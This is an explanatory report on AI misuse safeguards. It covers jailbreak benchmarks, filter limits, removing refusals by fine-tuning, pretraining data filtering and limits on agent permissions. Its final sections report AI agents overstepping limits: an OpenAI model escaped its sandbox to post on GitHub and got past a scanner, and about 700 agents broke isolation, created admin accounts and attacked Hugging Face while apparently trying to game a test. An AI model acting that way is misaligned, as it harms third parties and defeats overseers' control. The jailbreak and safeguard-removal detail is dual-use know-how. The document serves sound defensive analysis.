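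*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measures both how often models answer risky prompts and how often they refuse harmless ones, using 542 biology prompts written by 15 specialists. A model open to the general public should refuse 398 of them and answer the other 144, which are harmless, though many are close to a dangerous topic. The scores do not separate blocks by a filter from refusals by the model itself. Of 52 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest, refusing 96.4 per cent of the risky prompts, but it answered only 76.3 per cent of the harmless ones. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, refused 5.6 per cent of the risky prompts.

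The trade-off is weaker than it appears from those two models. Between May and July 2026, the share of risky prompts that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. A better classifier can reduce both missed risky prompts and wrongly refused harmless ones, whereas moving a threshold reduces one error by increasing the other.

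Agents doing laboratory analysis perform worse. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* compared 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The combinations refused between 7 and 74 per cent of routine tasks adapted from published research, and between 1 and 62 per cent of tasks that concealed a hazard. Even the strictest combination therefore let through more than a third of the hazardous tasks.

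### FAR.AI's test of four models

In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compares how well leading companies' defences resist jailbreaks. The study tested four flagship models through their APIs, using 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. In each domain, half the requests were technical questions that specialists had reviewed, and half were plainly malicious.

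The team assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together 500 more. To count as a universal jailbreak for a domain, a combination had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in that domain, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75 per cent of all 72.

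| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The tester's experience made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the tester's combinations worked in at least one domain, compared with 6 per cent of the random ones. Results also varied by domain. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, while the tester found 10 for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. The other four domains were no better protected on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3, and some were worse.

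The two zeros are good results, but they don't rule out a working jailbreak. If none of 1,000 random draws succeeds, the true success rate is probably below about 0.3 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence). In a pool of 100 million combinations, up to about 300,000 could still work. From the same results, Timm and colleagues estimate that if a universal jailbreak of this kind exists for either model, finding it at random would probably cost more than $14,200 in any one domain. The automated graders also missed about 24 per cent of the successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample, so the true counts may be higher.

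Most importantly, the test excluded adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses a model's responses or internal workings to improve the next attempt. Timm and colleagues left them out because they cost too much to run at this scale, but noted that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The test also excluded agents and did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. The dollar figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

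The test also didn't isolate the filters, since a request could fail because of a filter, the model's own training or both. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. This is plausible, given that Anthropic and OpenAI both deployed such systems in mid-2025, but the test can't show how much each layer contributed.

FAR.AI used its findings to write a Minimal Standard, under which developers should ensure that no known or easily found combination of these techniques works reliably. A model that fails the standard lacks defences that other companies already use, but one that passes may still be insecure for the reasons above.

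Cunningham and colleagues report on more determined attackers, whom Anthropic paid to test its two-stage filter. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one jailbreak that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, and none that drew answers to all eight. Attackers had found 13 such jailbreaks for an older filter in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the newer test would have produced three or four, so the evidence of improvement rests on few events. Specialists outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

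### Scores after release

More recent models still fail some of the time. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company updates as new models appear, gave these figures in early December 2026 for the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

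In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3 per cent against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

It is tempting to put such a figure straight into a layers-of-protection calculation as the filter's probability of failure on demand. But it describes one attempt, and a person can make many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

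1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2.9 per cent chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success passes one half at the 24th attempt. Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failures, which raises the chance, and a developer may close an account after the first few suspicious requests, which lowers it. A single success also yields only one answer, and a weapon would require many. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, finds no agreed method for judging whether such safeguards are effective or for comparing them across models.

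A measured refusal rate can also go out of date within weeks. When Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four models in July, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on risky prompts had fallen by 15 percentage points and Grok 4.20's by 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate had risen, and Claude Opus 4.8's had stayed about the same.

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the BioTIER benchmark, now runs it regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3 per cent of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7 per cent on 5 November, while still refusing almost all the risky ones. Over about a month, Grok 4.7's refusals of risky prompts fell from 88.5 to about 80 per cent. SecureBio traced both changes to blocks at the API, which suggests that the filters caused them rather than the models.

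Opus 5.5 became more useful and Grok 4.7 became less safe without either model's name changing. Engineers at a fuel depot would revisit their safety analysis if a shut-off valve were replaced, but outsiders who rely on an AI company's filter may not learn that it has changed unless they test it again.

### A theoretical limit

Better engineering can reduce the failure rate, but a mathematical result gives reason to doubt that it can reach zero for every model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider a prompt filter that cannot access the model's internal workings and runs much faster than the model. It is reasonable to require speed, because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would itself need checking. They prove that someone could construct a model, and harmful prompts for it, such that no filter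 of this kind can tell those prompts from ordinary ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic messages that are quick to write but take a long computation, of predictable length, to open. The model has time to open one, but the filter does not. Blocking strange-looking prompts would not help, since the prompts in the proof look ordinary. In 1996, cryptographers proposed a way to make such puzzles, but its security depends on the unproved assumption that nobody can find a faster way to do a particular calculation.

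A second theorem covers output filters. It describes cases in which even a filter that runs for longer than the model cannot tell harmful answers from safe ones, provided that judging harm is itself difficult.

Neither theorem shows that any existing model has this weakness, and Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their main proof behave in a contrived way. They reply that contrived weaknesses have appeared in real systems before. In 2016 an attacker stole more than $60 million through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that experts had treated as a theoretical edge case.

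The condition about internal access matters more for current designs. Anthropic's probe reads the model's activations, so the theorem about prompt filters does not apply to it. However, nobody has proved that a probe would succeed where an external filter fails. The theorems give risk analysts a reason never to set the probability of failure to zero, but they don't establish what number to use instead.

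### Is a filter tied to one pathway?

Filters are not entirely pathway-bound, because they can recognise attacks that their developers have never come across. Cunningham and colleagues used 7,000 jailbreak attempts by people whose work had played no part in training the classifiers, and the best probe let through only about 1.4 per cent. Timm and colleagues reworked public jailbreaks, because companies often patch the exact wording in circulation, and still found no universal jailbreak against two of the four models.

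A filter can also cover new routes into the same service. If a developer lets its model open files or search the web, the existing classifier can check the text the model retrieves. Harmful intent is harder to catch when it is spread over many messages, and long agent tasks make this problem worse.

Developers can also change filters quickly. Opus 5.5's behaviour changed between two tests a week apart, so a developer can evidently deploy a new version of a filter within days. Preparing that version may take longer. Anthropic needed several weeks to rewrite and retrain Fable 5's biology classifier. By contrast, a developer can't update a safeguard inside a downloaded model at all.

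Recognition still has gaps, and different companies can share them. In the BioTIER test, one topic, which Marshall and colleagues do not name for safety reasons, accounted for 42 to 45 per cent of the risky prompts that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that topic. An attacker who moved from one company to the next would often find the same gap, a common-cause failure across companies that may never have shared information.

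A filter's position is still the harder limit, because retraining it does nothing about traffic that doesn't pass through it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report*, point out that people can use and modify open-weight models without the original developer's oversight. Filters therefore protect only the service they run on, where they can stop more than one style of jailbreak but much less than everything an attacker might use.

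Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts, and that someone who also tried five other models would get answers to only 388. They did not check whether the answers were correct, and a weaker model may give worse ones. A strict filter on the most capable model can therefore still withhold better answers, as long as that model stays ahead of the models anyone can download. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* put that lead at about four months.

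## Fine-tuned variants: trained refusals compared with missing knowledge

Trained refusals and the gaps left by training-data filtering stay with a model when someone downloads it. Fine-tuning the model may then affect both, sometimes unintentionally. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) points out that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. If a company publishes such a weakened variant or sells access to it, someone with worse intentions can use it without doing any training.

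### What refusal training leaves in place

Developers build a language model in two main phases. During pretraining, the model learns most of what it knows by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. During post-training, which includes refusal training, the developer shapes how the model responds to people. In refusal training, the developer shows the model dangerous requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers, and adjusts the weights until the model tends to refuse the dangerous requests and help with the harmless ones. Many developers also have people or other models rate the answers, then train the model towards the highly rated ones.

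A model can be trained to refuse certain requests without losing anything it learned about chemistry or virology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. More fine-tuning can remove the wrapper, and it doesn't need much data because the abilities are still there.

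According to O'Brien and colleagues, researchers have consistently undone post-training safeguards within several hundred training steps, and often within a few dozen. Each step is a small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.

Those figures include "machine unlearning" methods, which try to suppress dangerous knowledge in a finished model rather than just train it to refuse. One of the strongest, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its activations become scrambled on forbidden subjects and stay the same on others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* concludes that unlearning suppresses harmful abilities in most situations but that adversarial users can easily bring them back. It warns that a company relying on such a fragile safeguard may release a model with more confidence than the evidence supports.

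### The safety gap

FAR.AI, which ran the jailbreak comparison of four flagship models, also built the Safety Gap Toolkit. The software tests an open-weight model as its developer shipped it, removes the safeguards, and tests it again. The score has two parts:

effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests the model complies with × share of related knowledge questions it gets right

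The safety gap is the difference between the scores before and after removal.

For the first part, Dombrowski and colleagues used an AI model to write 1,111 dangerous requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. For the second they used WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark), which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions. These cover background knowledge that is harmless in itself, so models rarely refuse to answer. The team tested two families of models, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. (Parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights.)

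Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous requests. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95 per cent but hardly changed the knowledge scores. On the biology questions, the smallest Llama model got about 55 per cent right and the largest about 85 per cent, with or without safeguards.

Suppose, for simplicity, that removing refusals raised compliance from 5 per cent to 95 per cent in both of those models. The smallest model's score would rise from 0.03 to 0.52, and the largest one's from 0.04 to 0.81. A developer who tests only the versions with refusals intact will see almost no change in score as its models get bigger, and will miss the growing amount of knowledge that the refusals hide. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

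The score is rough. A model with no relevant knowledge would get a quarter of the questions right by guessing, so if it complied with 95 per cent of requests, it would still score 0.24. Answering background questions is also much easier than giving someone working help with a weapon. Neither family had safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning.

Removing the safeguards can damage a model, but not reliably enough to count as protection. Fine-tuning the refusals away typically lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia by 10 to 30 percentage points, and by less in larger models. A second removal technique had little effect on quality.

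Given these figures, an analyst doing a layers-of-protection analysis has to score trained refusals separately for people who fine-tune the model and people who don't. The refusals fail less than 1 time in 20 when someone types a dangerous request into an unmodified Llama model, but nearly every time when someone fine-tunes the model first. A larger model also gives the person who fine-tunes it more help.

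### Leaving the subject out

O'Brien and colleagues tried the other approach, keeping a subject out of pretraining. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes open models, and the British government's AI Security Institute. They filtered weapons-related biology out of the training text in up to two stages.

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on the subject. A simple program then looked for those terms in every document. More than 90 per cent of documents contained fewer than two, and these went straight into the training set.
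2. A small classifier, which the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated how likely each one was to contain the unwanted material. Documents above a threshold were out.

Searching for words first saves computing, because an ordinary processor can do it quickly and it leaves less than a tenth of the text for the classifier, which needs expensive chips. The filtering used 0.83 per cent as much computing as the training and took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

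The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from a general collection of web text and the last 50 billion from a mix with more scientific and instructional material. The team trained one model on unfiltered text. The others differed from it only in their data, so any difference in their scores comes from the filtering.

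Most of the filtering relied on the crude keyword search alone. For the first 500 billion tokens, the main filtered models were trained without any of the documents that the search caught, which were 8.42 per cent of the total. The "strong filter" treated the final 50 billion tokens the same way. The "weak filter" also used the classifier on those final tokens, to keep harmless documents that happened to contain the keywords.

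Missing knowledge was hard to measure with the biology questions from WMDP, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, when blind guessing should score 25. The team removed every question that three other models could guess from the answer options alone, which left 868. They also ran a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

On the second version, the filtered models scored at about chance level, and on the multiple-choice questions they did much worse than the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated ability in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. However, EleutherAI's blog post about the work, *Deep Ignorance*, mentions a small drop in general knowledge with the strong filter.

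Before fine-tuning, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering and took much less effort. The team then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, using text from the same collection of papers as the test questions. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of this training. The filtered models also improved, but they were still behind the unfiltered model at the end. The contrast was greater when the fine-tuning wasn't meant to undo the safeguards. Training on Wikipedia articles that contained no weapons-related biology undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

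The team also tried teaching the models false biology. They had an AI model rewrite the papers to include errors and mixed the results into the last phase of training. This mostly failed, and further training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess.

### How much protection 10,000 steps gives

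EleutherAI calls the result resistance rather than robustness, because nobody on the team expects a filter to withstand unlimited training on good data. The 10,000 steps are more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood, but they took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues observe that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run a few thousand more.

Such a person may lack training data. WMDP, including its papers and questions, cost more than $200,000 to create, even though its makers considered the material fairly harmless. Building a collection of truly dangerous text would require rarer expertise. O'Brien and colleagues hope that building such a collection will be the bottleneck, but they say nobody yet understands how the effort put into it relates to how well it works.

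An attacker can undo a trained refusal by fine-tuning the model on almost any examples of a model complying. Undoing training data filtering requires text about the missing subject, because the attacker has to teach that subject to the model. Filtering therefore stays resource-bound only as long as that text is hard to obtain.

The experiment has limitations. The models were small and deliberately undertrained, and they had not been through the post-training that turns a model into a chatbot. The tests were multiple-choice questions, which are a weak measure of how well a model could help with a long project. The team used the best fine-tuning attacks it could devise, but a cleverer attack might do more with fewer steps.

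An engineer would also want to audit the filter. Several leading developers have mentioned filtering their pretraining data for safety, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. An outsider can download an open-weight model and probe it for gaps, but without those details can't tell whether a gap comes from careful filtering or from the model being weak at biology in general.

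### When the knowledge arrives another way

A model whose weights lack certain knowledge can still use that knowledge if the prompt supplies it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than chance when they saw only the question ("closed-book"), but came close to the unfiltered model when the prompt also included the summary ("open-book").

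Circuit breaking did well on the open-book questions because it interferes with the model whenever the subject comes up, wherever the information came from. A model with both safeguards also resisted these questions. But every defence failed when the team fine-tuned the models and then also supplied the text.

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning on the missing subject | Relevant text in the prompt | Both together |
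|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | Fails quickly | Holds | Fails |
| Data filtering | Holds in part | Mostly fails | Fails |
| Circuit breaking and filtering | Holds in part | Holds | Fails |

The two safeguards in the bottom row compensate for each other's weaknesses, but an attacker can target both at once, so multiplying their failure probabilities would greatly underestimate the chance that both fail.

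It is less clear how much harm the open-book result implies. The questions were supposed to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary. The filtered models showed that they could find an answer in a paragraph, which is much easier than turning many papers into a plan. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a search tool can find dangerous information, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model would contribute little. That argument is convincing for a fact in a single paper, but weaker when the difficulty is understanding and combining many papers, because a capable model with a search tool could help with that.

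Other models can also supply the missing knowledge. Because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, one developer's filtering does little to limit access to that knowledge unless other developers filter too.

EleutherAI suggests that a developer that keeps its weights private could train a filtered model and give vetted scientists a version that can read the sensitive papers from a database. Everyone else would get the same model without the database. The protection would then depend on the vetting as well as on the model's missing knowledge.

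### Filtering words instead of documents

Discarding whole documents can remove a harmless article because of one risky paragraph. It can also miss risky sentences in articles that look harmless, and a model can learn from these fragments. For example, OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some basic French from quotations in the English documents its developers trained it on.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens. Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while keeping biology. A classifier labels each token using the words on both sides of it, since a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or to software. The more thorough of their two methods replaces each medical token with a blank marker, and the model never learns to predict the original token.

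The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered one on medical text. At the largest size, the unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the compute used to train the filtered one. If whole documents were filtered instead, it would need about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size.

The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. They answered open questions about health with sentences such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

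Undoing the filter takes far less training than the figure of 7,000 might suggest. Rathi and Radford measured this separately by fine-tuning the models on medical papers until they matched an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model needed about 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with a leading unlearning method, and the document-filtered model needed about 1.5 times as many. As model size increased, the filtered models' lead over unlearning widened, but all the models, including the filtered ones, needed less fine-tuning to recover relative to the compute used in their original training.

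Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject filtered out of its training data. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. This contrasts with earlier work on offensive language, which found that models that saw less of it were worse at recognising it. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing medical and ordinary requests at similar rates. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only has to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. Consistent with this, their filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer that had removed two subjects might therefore struggle to make a model treat them differently.

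It is unclear whether any of this holds for the largest models. Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might master a subject from the few passages the filter misses. In their tests, even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold compensated for a poor classifier but removed more useful text and hurt the models' general performance.

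### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot provided a test on a model more than 1,500 times the size of Rathi and Radford's largest. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that the company had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class.

Moonshot noticed that its models got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during post-training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material scattered through the general data for a middle phase of training, and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security data from both and kept the general coding tasks.

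The company then measured the effect with an in-house test, in which a model has to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
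| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor. With them it scored 47.7 points higher, so the cuts prevented about a sixth of the improvement. That difference doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Neither result would reassure the owner of vulnerable software, since an attacker whose model fails on one target can move to the next.

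According to Maier, Moonshot did not want an open release to extend the absolute frontier of cyber ability, which is a narrower aim than making the model harmless. It said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The model's scores are consistent with Moonshot also trying not to extend the frontier among open models, since the uncut version would have overtaken DeepSeek's model and the released version did not. Moonshot also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

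This comparison is valuable evidence about filtering because companies rarely publish one. However, *Deep Ignorance* filtered data from the start of pretraining, whereas Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the weights already contained whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Filtering from the start might have achieved more. The scores also describe the models as Moonshot trained them, so they do not show how quickly someone else's fine-tuning would restore the missing capabilities.

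### Skills that overlap with ordinary programming

Biology was a favourable subject for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on scientific facts because they are precise and come from a small part of the training text. They don't expect it to work on tendencies, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests, which need no specialised knowledge. In earlier experiments with text showing such tendencies, some filtered models were easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes this unevenness as an obstacle to treating data filtering as the AI equivalent of inherently safer design, because a developer can't assume that it will work for a given hazard.

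Hacking falls somewhere between a set of facts and a tendency. Part of it is knowledge, such as how particular kinds of flaws arise. Much of it is skill at reading unfamiliar code, working out what a program will do with strange input, and debugging failed attempts. Programmers use the same skills every day, and companies advertise these skills when selling models.

K3 gives some reason to think that trained refusals and missing knowledge can occur separately. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported on a government evaluation in which K3 failed to run its own code in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training one model on another's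 outputs, may explain the shortfall. This is a guess, though it would make sense if the outputs contained little about attacks.

The separation didn't last. K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's test rose from 33.3 to 81 per cent even though the company had removed the security data from its further training. Some of that material may have remained, but most of the gain probably came from general coding practice, which made the model better at exploiting code.

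The design of the test also matters, because each model received the program's source code and a short hint, much as the filtered models in the open-book test received the relevant summary. A filter can remove a model's knowledge of a flaw, but the code supplied in this test contained the flaw. Real attackers can often get the source code too, because it is public for much widely used software.

In biology, the hope was that good training text would be expensive to assemble. But an attacker who wanted to train missing security knowledge back into a model would have plenty of text to work with, because software vulnerability reports and the corrections that follow them are published so that users know what to fix.

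Filtering might still help with narrower targets, such as specialised knowledge of power station machinery, which few programmers need and few websites describe. No experiment discussed here has tested that. For broader skills, Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier removes text *about* a subject, while the text that contributes most to an ability may be about something else. They propose filtering by measured influence, which means estimating how much each piece of text contributes to the unwanted ability and removing the pieces that contribute most. If the text that contributes most to hacking is ordinary programming text, such a filter would identify it correctly, but the developer still couldn't remove it without making the model worse at programming.

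## Limits on what agents can reach

A developer that can't remove hacking skill from a model without making it a worse programmer can still decide what the model may connect to. A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a program that carries out its requests to use tools, such as opening a file or running a database query, and returns the results. The model then writes its next request, and the loop may continue for minutes or days. The agent acts on the world only through that program and its permissions, so a company can set limits there that don't depend on what the model knows.

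### Harmless steps that add up

Text classifiers work best when the danger is visible in a single exchange. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* points out that an agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. For example, reading a customer list, compressing a file and uploading a file are routine office work, but together they are data theft if the upload goes to the wrong destination.

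OpenAI encountered this problem with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a task in which the model was to post its results only on Slack. The public project it was contributing to asked for results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a gap in its sandbox and posted them there. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. After a scanner blocked its first attempt, the model got past the scanner with steps that each looked acceptable.

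OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session until the user has checked it. In replays of earlier episodes, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. But such a monitor, like a filter, has to recognise misbehaviour to stop it, and the test was small and covered only kinds of failure the company already knew about.

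### What an agent needs

Limits on resources don't require anyone to recognise misuse. If an agent's account has no permission to delete records, the agent can't use that account to delete them, whether the cause is a jailbreak, a mistake or a plan of the model's own. A company can limit six things in particular:

- **Credentials.** The agent gets its own password or digital key, which covers only the records and actions its job requires and soon expires.
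- **Network connections.** The agent can contact the machines on a short list and no others.
- **Files.** The agent works on copies in one folder.
- **Money.** The bank or billing system enforces a cap.
- **Computing time.** The job ends after a fixed period, and the agent cannot start further jobs.
- **A stop switch.** Somebody with the authority to use it can end the job, and the agent has no access to the controls.

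All of these limits have to be enforced outside the model. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents and found that the developers typically relied on policies written into the prompt. One developer worried that the agent could violate such rules, so they "are not really constraints". Another developer's agent drew the cybersecurity team's attention by trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer. A developer can use the prompt to tell an agent not to do that, but running the agent from an account without permission to delete the folder is much stronger protection.

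Limiting what agents can reach makes them less useful. Lee and colleagues found that developers often controlled risks by reducing the autonomy and flexibility that made their agents worth building. Because the developers also lacked reliable ways to check whether their controls worked, many of those controls would fail AIChE's requirement that a protection layer be auditable.

### An agent that updates a database

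Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to keep its supplier records up to date. Suppliers send forms with new email addresses and bank details, and the agent copies the changes into a database. Its credential covers only the supplier records. The agent can connect only to the database, has no money to spend and may run for 20 minutes a night. A filter checks each message it writes, and a manager can stop it.

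The company then adds an email tool so that the agent can ask suppliers to confirm their changes. The agent still has no internet connection of its own, but the mail server does, so the agent can now send out anything it can read.

Later, the company sets up a second agent, which pays invoices every Friday using bank details from the database. Nobody has altered the records agent, and its spending limit is still zero, but it can now redirect a payment by changing an account number.

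| Check on the records agent | After the email tool arrives | After the payments agent arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on single messages | Still runs, but may see only a polite email with an attachment | Still runs, but a changed account number looks like routine work |
| Credential for supplier records only | Still limits what the agent can change, but not where copies go | Still applies, but a permitted change can now move money |
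| Connection to the database only | No longer keeps data inside the company | No longer keeps the agent's influence inside the database |
| No money to spend | Still applies | No longer enough, because the payments agent can spend |
| 20 minutes a night | Still applies | Still applies, but the payments agent needs its own limit |
| Stop switch | Ends the job, but cannot recall a sent email | Has to stop both agents and any waiting payments |

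The network limit broke down because it covered only direct connections. Write A → B if A can send data or commands to B. The company had ruled out "agent → internet" but then created

agent → mail server → internet

An agent may be able to reach everything at the end of such a chain, however long. To find out what a new tool changes, the company has to follow every chain that the tool completes, including those that run through other agents.

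A fix can also fail if the agent can change what the fix relies on. The company might limit the email tool to addresses in the supplier records, but the agent can edit those records. A better fix is for an employee to phone the supplier before anyone pays into a new account. This check would apply whether the account number came from a faulty agent, a hijacked one or a forged form.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

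OpenAI made a similar mistake about indirect connections, on a much larger scale, in July 2026. It was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off the safeguards that its customers' models run with to measure the two models' full abilities. It therefore relied mainly on isolation to contain the agents. Each agent ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents from contacting one another. However, they shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service had a route to the internet.

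METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the shared service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to analyse much of this material, but OpenAI confirmed the figure of 700, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

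The agents ran code on 41 parts of the live system that serves Hugging Face's datasets. They obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of source code. In related activity, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created there. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

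Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed in the messages. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, while OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the solutions. On either account, the initiating event was a set of faulty test tasks, which few analysts would have listed as a possible cause in a bow-tie diagram.

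OpenAI had received warnings. Agents had reached the internet through the same service by 26 May, and around that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. On 27 June an alert led responders to a test run in which agents were exchanging messages, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. After the service crashed on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They closed the gaps they had found, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents only on 20 July.

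Isolation from the internet and isolation between agents both depended on the shared service, although a diagram would show them as two barriers. The service's weaknesses were therefore a common cause of failure, like the stuck gauge at Buncefield. That one service could connect any of the 719,400 possible pairs among the 1,200 agents.

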